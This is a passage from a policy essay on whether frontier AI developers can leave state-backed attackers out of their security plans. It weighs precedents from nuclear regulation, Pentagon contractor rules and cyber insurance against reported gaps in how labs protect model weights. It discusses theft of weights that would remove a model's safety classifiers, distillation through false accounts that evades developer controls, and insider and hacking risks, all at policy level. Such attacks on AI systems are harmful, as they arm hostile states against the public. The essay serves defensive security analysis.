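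Developers also seem to have had plenty of room to improve their security below that limit without help from an intelligence agency. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in *Situational Awareness* that the leading laboratories compared their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than with key national defence projects. In her later talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on parts of SL4. She was guessing, as companies don't publish this, and some have improved since.

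The argument therefore uses "stop" in two senses. If it means complete protection against the best-resourced states, premise 2 is true, but premise 3 then releases the developer only from guaranteeing complete protection. The developer would still have to provide whatever partial protection it could. If "stop" means making any real difference, premise 3 would release the developer from providing any protection, but premise 2 is false. The conclusion that a developer may leave states out altogether needs the first meaning in premise 2 and the second in premise 3.

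### When inability is an excuse

The idea behind premise 3 is familiar and reasonable. Few people would blame a passer-by who can't swim for failing to rescue a drowning man when a lifeguard is on duty. Law and economics has a more technical version, which assigns liability to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost.

Rosenzweig, a former US homeland security official, explains it with a railway whose engines throw sparks into a hayfield. If moving the hay would cost a farmer $1,000 and devices to catch the sparks would cost the railway $100,000, the farmer should move the hay. If more than 100 such farmers live along the line, the railway should buy the devices. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, it would not matter whom the law made liable, because the parties would pay one another until they reached the cheapest arrangement.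 Real bargaining is expensive because the railway knows more about its engines than the farmers do, and 100 farmers find it hard to act together. So the law should place liability on whoever seems able to avoid the harm most cheaply.

Developers can draw some support from this. A government that already runs a counterintelligence service can use what it learns to protect ten companies, which is cheaper than each company building its own. Rosenzweig also says that it would be "unjust in the extreme" to make internet providers liable for attacks without giving them the legal authority to respond. The same applies to a developer that isn't allowed to read classified warnings or strike back at an intruder.

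But Rosenzweig uses the theory to argue the opposite about software. Buyers can't inspect the code, negotiate the terms or organise, so he thinks the companies that write software should probably be responsible for its defects. He adds that this depends on the costs, including slower innovation, and that nobody has measured them properly. In *Least-Cost Avoiders in Online Fraud and Abuse*, Edelman (2010) asks a similar question about online services, which now include deployed AI models. The operator of an online service could often prevent the fraud that outsiders commit through it.

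Rosenzweig treats cyber security as a bundle of different goods, each of which may have its own least-cost avoider. Split up in the same way, defence against states looks like this:

| Task | Who can probably do it most cheaply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous request, or notice a suspicious account | Developer | Only the developer sees the traffic |
| Limit which employees can reach the weights | Developer | It designs the systems and assigns the work |
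| Learn that a foreign service is planning a theft | Government | It already collects intelligence and can warn many companies |
| Find out whether a job applicant works for a foreign service | Both together | The government holds the files, and the developer does the hiring |
| Punish the state afterwards | Government | Companies may not impose sanctions or use force |
| Repair the waterworks that a state's hackers attack | The owner, with government help | Staff must fix fragile equipment that can't be switched off |

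Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, draw a similar division for weapons. They think the focus on a lone terrorist with a virus has left threats from states and organised groups dangerously under-examined. Companies lack the classified intelligence to understand those threats, while governments don't fully understand what the models can do and don't have the developers' records of suspicious users. Neither side can do the whole job, so they want security-cleared people from both to work on it together. If Hersman and Nelson are right, premise 3 rarely applies in its simple form, because it assumes that one party is able and the other is not.

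Inability is also a poor excuse when people bring it on themselves. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is still to blame. Some of the developers' weakness against states is similar, because they choose how quickly to train the next model, how much to spend on security, how many employees can access the weights and how easily a stranger can open an account. Brundage speaks of a knob that trades security against convenience, and developers control it.

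Other limits do come from outside the developer. When Brundage wrote, the chip features that might keep weights encrypted while a model runs did not work for production-size models, and a developer can't buy hardware that chip makers haven't built. It also can't check job applicants against an intelligence agency's files. A fair version of premise 3 would excuse a developer for these limits and hold it responsible for the rest.

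Companies also have little incentive to find out how much they could do. Carr found that the owners of infrastructure accept responsibility for security only as far as it is profitable. This problem is worse for frontier developers. Brundage points out that if a theft from a company never becomes public, the country's security may suffer while the company loses neither money nor reputation. CNAS (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a decades-old tendency among the large organisations that build and run digital systems to pass the cost of security on to others. Somebody other than the company ought to check its claim that it can't do more.

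A developer also differs from the passer-by in the drowning example because the passer-by did not create the danger, while the developer made the thing the state wants to steal and earns money from it. Ji and Lohn base their claim about AI companies' responsibility largely on this point. People generally expect more from someone who stores explosives than from the neighbours, even if both would be equally helpless against a burglar.

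A defender might reply that steelmakers also make something foreign armies use, and nobody expects them to stop the tanks. But steel is sold everywhere, so one mill's refusal to sell it changes nothing. A developer's refusal matters more when its model can do what no other available model can, and its responsibility is heaviest during the months when that is true. The comparison with steel becomes much better once anyone can download an equivalent model.

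### A bank and a foreign army

Suppose a foreign army invades and empties a bank's vault. Nobody would say the bank should have been ready for tanks. Protecting the country from invasion is the government's duty, the government has an army for that purpose, and the bank could not have resisted. The bank is therefore right to plan only for robbers.

The example supports a narrow exclusion for attacks so large that no private organisation has to prepare for them. Attacks by RAND's top class of attacker could reasonably count as that large.

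Most state operations against companies look very different from an attack with tanks. The foreign government sends someone with false papers to open an account, or pays a clerk to copy a key. A bank's ordinary precautions work reasonably well against these operations, and it would be odd to drop them because the thief works for a state. In his 2003 cyber security strategy, which Carr quotes, George W. Bush took much the same view of hackers, holding that the US government neither could nor should protect private banks' networks for them. So the government expected American banks to protect their own networks, whoever was attacking, even though they could leave tanks to the army.

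The contents of the vault matter as well. When thieves steal money, most of the loss falls on the bank, its customers and its insurers, so the bank has a strong incentive to buy a good lock. If the vault held samples of a deadly virus, a theft would endanger people elsewhere who never agreed to the arrangement. Most of us would want a much stronger vault, or would ask why a bank was keeping the virus at all. Stolen model weights fall somewhere between money and the virus, and become more like the virus as models become more useful for attacks.

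### A laboratory that could wait

A laboratory might, for example, be about to train a model that would greatly help a state's hackers. Its security would keep out criminals, but a capable intelligence service could probably steal the weights. Its engineers believe that after another year of security work, such a service would need a much larger and riskier operation to steal them. The laboratory can start training now or wait a year.

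This laboratory cannot rely on Premise 3, because it can prevent the theft of the model this year by not training it this year. Delaying the release would keep state operators from using the model under false names, but it would not prevent theft, since the weights exist as soon as training is under way. To prevent theft, the laboratory has to delay the training itself or do it on machines that are already secure.

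A year may be optimistic. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, warns that secure data centres, protected supply chains and safeguards that can withstand determined states take years to build. According to the forum summary *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, reaching the top level, SL5, may take perhaps five years of research and development, and government will probably have to help, partly because companies have little reason to spend so much. A laboratory that starts this work only when a dangerous model is nearly ready has caused its own problem. But holding off on training anything powerful until SL5 is reached might take half a decade, and the case for waiting gets weaker as the wait gets longer.

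The main objection, which Anthropic makes, is that a laboratory that pauses alone only lets less careful rivals take the lead. This objection is weak when the laboratory has a clear lead. It is stronger when several companies are level, because the state can steal a similar model from a competitor, and the laboratory that paused has then given up business and influence for a small gain in safety.

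Mowshowitz is unconvinced. He points out that Anthropic's published plan does not cover the situation he thinks most likely, in which a strong competitor has worse safeguards and nobody has a significant lead. He presumes the company would then go ahead. He also argues that a developer has to commit firmly to keeping the physical ability to pause, and worries that without this commitment it may not even consider pausing. That criticism directly challenges premise 3, because a company that lets its ability to stop lapse can later say truthfully that it can't stop. He would also be surprised if a company did not need to aim for at least the standard it recommends for everyone. He has less of an answer to the competitive problem itself, because a pause by one of several companies does not put the capability out of a state's reach.

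The competitive argument is that waiting would do no good, or would do harm, because of what other companies would do. This may well be right in some cases, but it is a different argument from the one in the four premises. Whether it is right doesn't depend on whether any government defends anybody, so the government's duty doesn't support it.

### Whether anyone is doing the job

A defender could try to do without premise 4 by arguing that governments have the duty, so they are at fault if they neglect it. That may settle who deserves the blame after an attack, but it doesn't make it reasonable for a developer to drop a precaution that it knows nobody else is taking.

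History gives a reason not to assume that the government is providing defence against states. In 2000 Michael Vatis, an FBI official, told Congress that protecting private networks was "clearly the role of the private sector", and that the government had neither the responsibility nor the expertise for it. Five years later Congress heard that industry thought the larger threats were the government's responsibility.

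## What it takes for a government to have accepted the job

When a government and an industry each think a threat is the other's problem, it can go undefended for years without anyone breaking a promise. A developer that relies on a handoff therefore needs a way to tell whether a government has really taken the job. A handoff counts as accepted if it passes five tests:

1. A named public body has said that the job is its own.
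2. The law gives that body the power to do it.
3. The body has the staff, money and technical access it needs.
4. Information flows both ways between the body and the companies.
5. Someone answers for failure, for example to a court or a legislature.

The tests apply to each task separately. A government might agree to look for spies among a developer's staff but do nothing about customers who use false names, in which case the developer has handed off only the search for spies.

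American nuclear regulators, the Pentagon and cyber insurers have all had to settle who deals with hostile states. The tests for whether a government has accepted the job come from what made those arrangements work or what they lacked.

### Nuclear power

In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, worried that Cuba might bomb them and wanted the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then licensed reactors, to consider this before it granted a permit. The AEC refused, and in September 1967 it made its existing practice a rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the rule when it took over the AEC's licensing work. Under the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), an applicant need not take measures specifically against attack or sabotage by an enemy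 of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The rule still appeared in the government's online copy of the regulations in July 2026 (eCFR, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*).

Siegel went to court and lost. The AEC had argued that a civilian company can't predict how an enemy will attack, that the country has always relied on its military for this kind of defence, and that much of the relevant information is secret. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*, Judge McGowan (1968) accepted that requiring protection against foreign attack would stifle civilian nuclear power. He thought Congress had expected an applicant to prove its plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might have in its arsenal by 1984.

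McGowan decided only that the AEC was allowed to leave enemy attack out of consideration, not whether anyone could protect Turkey Point. The AEC had said that defence against enemies belonged to "the nation's defense establishment" and the agencies with internal security functions. That statement alone would fail the first test, because one agency was assigning work to others without naming them.

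The NRC also tells operators which attackers they do have to withstand, in a list called the design basis threat. According to the NRC, the list has been in its regulations since 1979. The version in force in July 2026, in eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, covers well-trained attackers who are willing to die and may have military skills, automatic weapons, explosives and a helper inside the plant. They may arrive in several groups, by land or water, and may use truck bombs or boat bombs. Operators must also prepare for cyber attacks.

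The NRC revised this list after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains that the list does not depend on the attackers' identity, sponsors or nationality. A plant has to be ready for a trained squad with an inside helper, whoever sent it, but only up to what a private security force can reasonably be expected to defeat. That limit depends partly on the law, because private guards can't own the heaviest weapons.

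Air attack falls outside that limit. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the draft asked the NRC to consider steel barriers or something similar against aircraft. The NRC refused, saying that active defence against aircraft was the job of other federal bodies, and this time it named them: the military commands NORTHCOM and NORAD, the Transportation Security Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration. In March 2006 it had brought the Pentagon, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security together for an exercise about an aircraft attack on a plant, which confirmed who was responsible for what. Operators kept some responsibility, because the NRC had ordered them to plan for keeping the fuel cool after a large fire or explosion.

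The NRC also solved much of the secrecy problem that the AEC had used to justify the exclusion. It regularly reviews threats with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. It keeps details such as the exact weapons in restricted documents, which it shares with cleared people who need them, including industry representatives. Operators must report security events to the NRC, which in 2005 asked them to do so within 15 minutes. A government that wants AI developers to defend against states could share threat information in a similar way.

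Several commenters wanted the NRC to mark exactly where the operator's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The NRC replied that a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable. It expects guards to keep resisting a force too strong for them, even if their resistance becomes less and less effective. The design basis threat is therefore a minimum for operators, and above it the operator's and the government's duties overlap. This is better than a clean split, because someone is still responsible for stopping an attacker slightly stronger than expected.

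The government's side has weaknesses even here. The NRC has no power to demand troops, and the aviation authority's notice only advised pilots to stay away from power plants. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and a local Californian group sued the NRC because it did not require operators to defend against an air attack like those of 11 September. A federal appeals court ruled for the NRC in 2009, according to ELR's case summary, *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). Courthouse News reported the judges' view that "adequate protection" does not mean "absolute protection". The NRC had to defend its decision in public, which is a form of accountability. But the ruling concerned what operators must do, and it gave nobody a way to find out whether a fighter aircraft would arrive in time.

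The balance may soon change. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed keeping the design basis threat but giving operators more freedom in how they meet it. Plants would no longer need at least ten armed responders, and tactical drills would fall from four a year to two. Operators could rely partly on police or other outside armed responders, or entirely on them with the NRC's prior approval. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the industry at least $557 million over 30 years. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the NRC's announcement that the old rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past.

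Edwin Lyman disagrees in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), a statement from the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists. He argues that local police have other priorities, may arrive late and lack the training to fight modern terrorists. He adds that the NRC has recently eliminated the security office it created after 2001. The NRC plans to publish the final rule on 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). If it adopts the proposal, some plants may hand part of their defence to a county police force. The third test, whether that force has enough trained officers close enough to the plant, will then matter a great deal.

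A developer who cites the nuclear exclusion should therefore also cite the regulation that comes with it. Reactor operators got their exclusion from a regulator that also sets their minimum defences, inspects them and can refuse them a licence, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves which attackers to defend against.

The reasons for the nuclear exclusion also apply poorly to AI. The NRC leaves air defence to the military largely because a company can't lawfully own the missiles, but no such law stops a developer from limiting who can copy its weights. Bombing a reactor is an obvious act of war, which gives hostile states a strong reason not to do it, whereas the theft of a model's weights may go unnoticed, and the thief can then use the model for years. Nuclear rules give even less guidance on the misuse of deployed models, because reactor operators don't serve remote users who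 can hide their identities.

### Defence contractors

The Pentagon is as responsible as any institution for defending Americans against foreign states, yet it requires its suppliers to defend themselves against state hackers. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) sets three levels of security for companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information. Level 2 has 110 requirements, many of them ordinary good practice, such as controlling who can log in. Level 3, for the most important programmes, adds 24 requirements aimed at advanced persistent threats.

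A company at Level 3 needs a round-the-clock security operations centre, a response team deployable within 24 hours, and penetration tests (simulated break-ins) at least once a year. Government assessors check it every three years. A senior company official must affirm each year that it still complies, and a false statement can lead to a fraud case. Contractors must also report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours. The National Security Agency offers them threat information and free help finding weaknesses.

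By the five tests, the Pentagon has accepted responsibility for setting the standard, inspecting companies and warning them. It has left the daily work of guarding their networks to the companies, even though it knows that foreign intelligence services are trying to get in. This is a problem for the view that defending a company against a state is naturally a government's job, but it doesn't prove that the companies can succeed. It is too early to judge how well Level 3 works, because under the timetable the Pentagon set in 2025, it becomes a standard condition of the relevant contracts only in November 2027.

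The Pentagon can impose all this because it is the customer. It can refuse a contract to a company that fails, and the company can include the cost of security in its price. A frontier developer earns much of its money from private customers who don't ask about foreign spies. CMMC also covers only the systems that hold or protect the Pentagon's information, so a developer with a defence contract could comply without changing how it guards its model weights.

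But CMMC is an example of a common rule easing the competition problem that Anthropic describes. Every company bidding for the same contract has to meet the same security level, so none loses it by spending money on security that its rivals skip.

### Cyber insurance

Insurers have also excluded attacks by states, but with no regulator or army behind them. In 2017, for example, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the US and British governments blamed the Russian military. The American drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, some of which refused to pay because Merck's policies excluded acts of war. The New Jersey courts sided with Merck, ruling that the exclusion was written for traditional warfare, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024.

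Insurers responded by making their exclusions clearer. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, starting in March 2023. The exclusion must apply at least to attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. This is narrower than excluding all state-backed attacks, because it depends on the damage as well as on who caused it. An insurer can still cover a company against ordinary theft by a foreign intelligence service.

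Insurers have a good reason to exclude state-run cyber attacks. They can pay for a fire at one factory because other factories don't burn down on the same day, but one piece of malware can hit thousands of customers at once and bankrupt the insurer. They withdrew from terrorism cover for a similar reason after the attacks of 2001, and in 2002 Congress created a federal programme to share the largest losses. The Treasury has to certify an attack as terrorism before the programme pays, and a state-run cyber attack may well not qualify.

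In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended that the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency assess whether catastrophic cyber losses needed a federal response. The Treasury asked for public comments that September. As of December 2026, no public backstop covers the losses that insurers exclude. Nobody has accepted responsibility for them, no fund exists to cover them, and no official will have to explain why a bankrupt victim got nothing. This gap can last so long because the exclusion protects insurers even when the government doesn't cover the losses.

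The insurance exclusion for state cyberattacks is also the precedent closest to the developers' position, but insurance decides who pays after an attack, while developers' safeguards are supposed to prevent one. The buyer of a cyber policy can read the exclusion and spend more on backups. People whom a state attacks with a stolen model never agreed to anything similar, and most won't know that the developer hadn't planned to defend against that state. Developers also build the model that the attacker uses, whereas insurers had no part in making NotPetya.

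### Why a meeting or a test agreement is not enough

The NRC's 2006 exercise was useful because the agencies taking part already had responsibilities to practise. A meeting between ministers and the heads of AI companies may improve trust and spread warnings, but it does not mean the government has accepted the job unless officials leave with tasks.

A testing agreement achieves more, because it lets government staff examine a developer's model, often before its release, and learn what it could do for a hostile state. The staff may also help the developer by reporting weaknesses in its safeguards. But finding out that a model can break into a well-defended network doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing that model. The government body has accepted only the job of testing unless it also has the power to act on its results and says it will use that power against state attackers.

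General statements of concern do the least to show that a government has accepted the job. A minister who warns that hostile states are targeting AI companies has described the threat without saying who will deal with it. Even a promise to "work with industry" lets each side assume the other is doing the hard part.

The fifth test requires that somebody can demand an explanation from the responsible body and change its leadership, budget or orders if the explanation is poor. It doesn't require a right to compensation or a promise of success. The police, for example, accept the job of catching burglars, yet a householder can rarely sue them for failing to prevent a burglary. That doesn't make them fail the test, so it isn't a reason to think that few public services would pass all five.

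An intelligence agency might already be protecting a developer's network in secret, and the tests would then wrongly show that the government hasn't accepted the job. The NRC publishes a general description of the attackers and restricts the details. A government could likewise announce which body protects frontier developers and keep its methods secret. Until it does, a developer with cleared staff may know that it has help, but outsiders can't tell whether it was reasonable for the developer to leave state-level threats out of its safeguards.

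## Who protects model weights from foreign theft

The case for handing responsibility to government is strongest for theft of model weights. Stealing weights is a crime, the most dangerous thieves work for foreign intelligence services, and countries run counterintelligence agencies to catch them. RAND also thought that the top level of protection would probably require help from the national security community. If a government has accepted any part of the defence against states, it is most likely this one.

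### How well developers guard the weights now

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic still highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states (retold in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 on RAND's security scale. At SL3 a developer can keep out crime syndicates but can't reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government.

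Anthropic told Reuters that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that it limits what it publishes about its security to avoid helping attackers (*China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, AsiaOne, 2026). OpenAI and RAND had not responded to Reuters when the story came out.

An assessor who can't look inside a company may miss both defences that the company keeps quiet and holes that it hasn't noticed. The reviews are therefore weak evidence on whether Anthropic is at SL3 or a little below, but much better evidence that it hasn't reached SL4, because Anthropic's own reports agree.

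In its *Risk Report: February 2026*, Anthropic keeps its 2025 policy's exclusion of state attackers, explaining that stopping those who can string together new zero-days "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This reason is plainer than the ones in the policy. Anthropic treats the gap as work it hasn't finished and does not suggest that the work belongs to a government.

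The report also still excludes sophisticated insiders, although RAND's SL3 should protect against a disgruntled employee with inside access. A company that excludes everyone who can access the weights leaves out some of the attackers that SL3 covers. That may be why the reviewers put Anthropic slightly below SL3, though this is a guess.

The February report lists ten controls that would hinder an ordinary thief. Someone who steals an employee's password still needs the employee's physical security key and an Anthropic-approved laptop. A second employee has to approve any request for the weights, and a privileged login lapses after an hour. The thief then has to move several terabytes through a network that limits how fast data can leave, while monitoring software looks for unusual patterns. Under RAND's SL4, moving the weights out would take about 20 years. Anthropic claims only that its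 limits make the theft slower and easier to notice.

A state can get around much of this by using an employee who already has approval or by exploiting a new flaw in the software that enforces the rules, the two cases Anthropic excludes.

Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026 and kept the exclusion. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a close reading on a security blog, the company now adds that no frontier developer, including itself, can stop nation-state attackers of this kind. Faisal notes that Anthropic also says it is investing heavily so that it can. Anthropic can't see inside its rivals' systems, so its statement about them is an informed guess. It also redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, which makes it hard for an outsider to judge how well they work.

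The August report gives reasons to expect the problem to get worse. Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from several suppliers, whose security varies. Models are also improving faster than defences, which helps determined attackers. The February report shows that Anthropic already served Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own service. A foreign intelligence service could steal a model by breaking into whichever company running a copy has the weakest security.

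The blog also describes a safeguard that theft would remove. In 2026 Anthropic judged its model Mythos 5 so good at hacking that it offered access by invitation only. It sold the general public a version called Fable 5, with classifiers that block more requests. The two models have identical weights, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have had Mythos 5 without those classifiers.

A foreign intelligence service that gained deep access to a leading AI company might now be able to steal research discoveries as well as model weights. In the week of the *Financial Times* story, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, said that unspecified discoveries by such companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. In a joint statement with other officials, it added that the risk was not immediate or widespread.

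Small teams can break into AI developers too. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, notes that they did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, to find flaws rather than exploit them. Breaking into part of a company is also far short of reaching its weights. But Hacktron needed only three people and a rival's chatbot, while RAND's SL3 should withstand ten experienced people working for months.

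Anthropic had its own lapse in April 2026. Contractors at firms that label its training data exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to its API. The key gave access to models including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The company took about two weeks to learn of the access, then shut it down within 90 minutes. The contractors did not obtain any weights.

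Brianna Rosen, who worked on the White House National Security Council and has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that both companies' security was well below what they would need against China. She thinks that improving it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees see sensitive material, all of which could slow the companies' work (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She also wants the US government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help.

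Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, put most of the responsibility on the companies. She saw a mismatch between the dangers they describe and what they spend on security, and said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Neither of them suggested that the government was already dealing with the problem. Their proposals fit together quite well, since a company held to a higher standard will need to know what threats it faces.

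### Developers build their own counterintelligence

AI companies have been taking their own security measures. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises another *Financial Times* investigation, from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and screens off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and former NSA director Paul Nakasone sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta houses its most advanced AI team in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

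Developers have reason to worry about their staff. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told US regulators that people using false identities had been applying for its jobs and that it expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors might pressure employees after they joined.

A developer can hire former intelligence officers for their skills, but it still can't check job applicants against the agencies' files. The strongest argument for government help is that companies can't buy this kind of screening.

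### What governments have offered

Governments have made many statements about protecting AI developers since 2023. The table sorts the main measures by whether they advise developers, require them to meet a standard, or have a public body protect them directly.

| Measure | What it does about theft | What a developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's AI Security Center, announced in 2023 | Publishes guidance on running AI securely, including how to guard weights | Advice |
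| Secure AI guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, 2023 | Sets out good practice, agreed with agencies in many other countries | Advice |
| US national security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Made foreign spying on American AI companies a top intelligence priority and told agencies to pass on threat information | Advice and a general promise of help |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Tells defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with developers against hackers and disloyal insiders | Advice |
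| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill introduced in June 2025 | Proposed that the NSA write a playbook on protecting advanced AI from theft by states | Advice |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | Tells the Pentagon to set security standards for the AI it buys, covering theft | A duty, for Pentagon suppliers |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Asks each signatory to name the attackers it will defend its models against | A duty, which need not extend to states |

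None of these puts a public body in charge of guarding a developer's weights. President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 came closest. It declared that the government would protect American AI companies' intellectual property from foreign intelligence services and help the companies where necessary. Three months later, President Trump took office, revoked the 2023 order that had called for the memorandum, and told his staff to review everything done under that order. A developer would be unwise to base its security plans on a policy that depends so heavily on who is president.

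Trump's AI Action Plan kept the idea of cooperation, but it aimed to enable private companies to protect their own innovations. Agencies would help companies do this rather than take over.

The NSA's centre can publish guidance and talk to companies, but it works mainly for the military, the intelligence agencies and their suppliers, and it can't give orders to private developers. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would not have changed this. A playbook could be very useful if it included what the NSA knows about foreign methods, perhaps in a classified annex, but developers could ignore it.

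Britain, where Google DeepMind has its London headquarters, is in a similar position. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so it knows a great deal about state hackers. But its guidelines for AI developers are voluntary, and so is the cyber security code for AI that the government published in January 2025.

Congress came closer to setting a real standard in the defence authorisation act that Trump signed in December 2025. The act requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft and disloyal staff, and to put them into contracts. Like the rules for other defence suppliers, these requirements apply only through Pentagon contracts.

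According to Anthropic's February report, its Claude Gov models, which it trains further for national security work, run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user needs a security clearance and has to work from an accredited network. The government therefore insists on serious protection for these models. But the most capable of them was developed from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold commercially through ordinary clouds, so a thief would target the less protected commercial model.

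The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep them adequately secure, and the Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Each signatory sets a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do. A March 2025 draft had set the minimum at RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3). METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template, based mainly on this part of the code, for companies that want to see what a compliance document might look like.

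The code covers states only as one of the other attackers a developer might expect. Anthropic has warned its investors that state-backed actors could put pressure on its employees, so it would be awkward for the company to claim that it doesn't expect states to attack. Even so, the code lets the developer judge first which attackers to expect, and regulators would have to challenge that judgement.

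### How the five tests come out

Governments have accepted some of the jobs involved in preventing theft. In the United States, the FBI is the lead agency for catching foreign spies inside the country. It has agents and legal powers, and it must prove its cases in court and answer to Congress. This system produced the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. But prosecution usually comes after the material has been copied, and a hacker working from a foreign intelligence headquarters may never be tried in the United States.

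Governments have partly accepted the job of warning developers about threats. Agencies publish advisories and have promised to share more, but Rosen's call for classified threat assessments suggests that companies still lack information they need. Information also flows poorly in the other direction. If Anthropic is right, RAND had to judge the company's security from outside. On the day of the *Financial Times* story, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to get access to AI developers' internal systems, according to AsiaOne. He was talking about assessing models and safety measures, but the same access would settle much of the dispute over whether Anthropic is at SL3.

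No American agency has publicly accepted responsibility for the daily work of guarding model weights. The NSA's legal responsibility covers the government's own national security systems, so a private developer would have to invite it in. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and public bodies defend their networks, works with private firms mostly on a voluntary basis. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, Congress could ask the FBI why it had missed the spies and the developer why its security was weak, but no government official would be accountable for the weak security.

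If the reviews are roughly right, neither company could stop state hackers, even with any secret help it may have had from an agency. Anthropic still says publicly that it can't keep them out.

### Whether governments could do it better

Governments don't clearly protect their own secrets any better. On the same Friday as the *Financial Times* story, the *New York Times*, citing US officials, reported that hackers tied to China had probably used AI to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. The hackers used Artex, an AI-powered tool that automates attacks and lets its operators hit many organisations in quick succession. Beijing routinely denies such accusations.

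Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, called on the administration to rebuild CISA. Job cuts have left the agency short of staff, and it has had no Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years, which weakens the case for developers to rely on it for their defence.

In June 2026 a body representing the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced AI might overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026).

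All this weakens the argument that developers are excused because the government can do what they can't. Government help could still be useful, since an agency that has lost some of its emails may still know that a particular job applicant works for a foreign service. Government offices are also harder to defend than model weights in one respect, because thousands of officials have to open and send documents every day, and a spy can steal a valuable one by copying only a few megabytes. Brundage pointed out that weights can be kept behind tight limits on outgoing data while customers keep using the model.

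The breaches are therefore mainly an argument against moving the weights onto government networks and relying on those networks to protect them. They are a much weaker argument against a law that sets a minimum level of security, or an agency that checks job applicants and passes on warnings, because the developer would still run its own defences.

### Copying a model without stealing the weights

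Distillation gives a copier part of what stolen weights would give, and it can be done through the same service the developer offers its customers. US agencies now treat it as a national security matter. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation that named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies said these companies had sent millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024 and had collected billions of tokens.

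According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They object to the use of false accounts and tricks to get around developers' controls. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral and widely used method.

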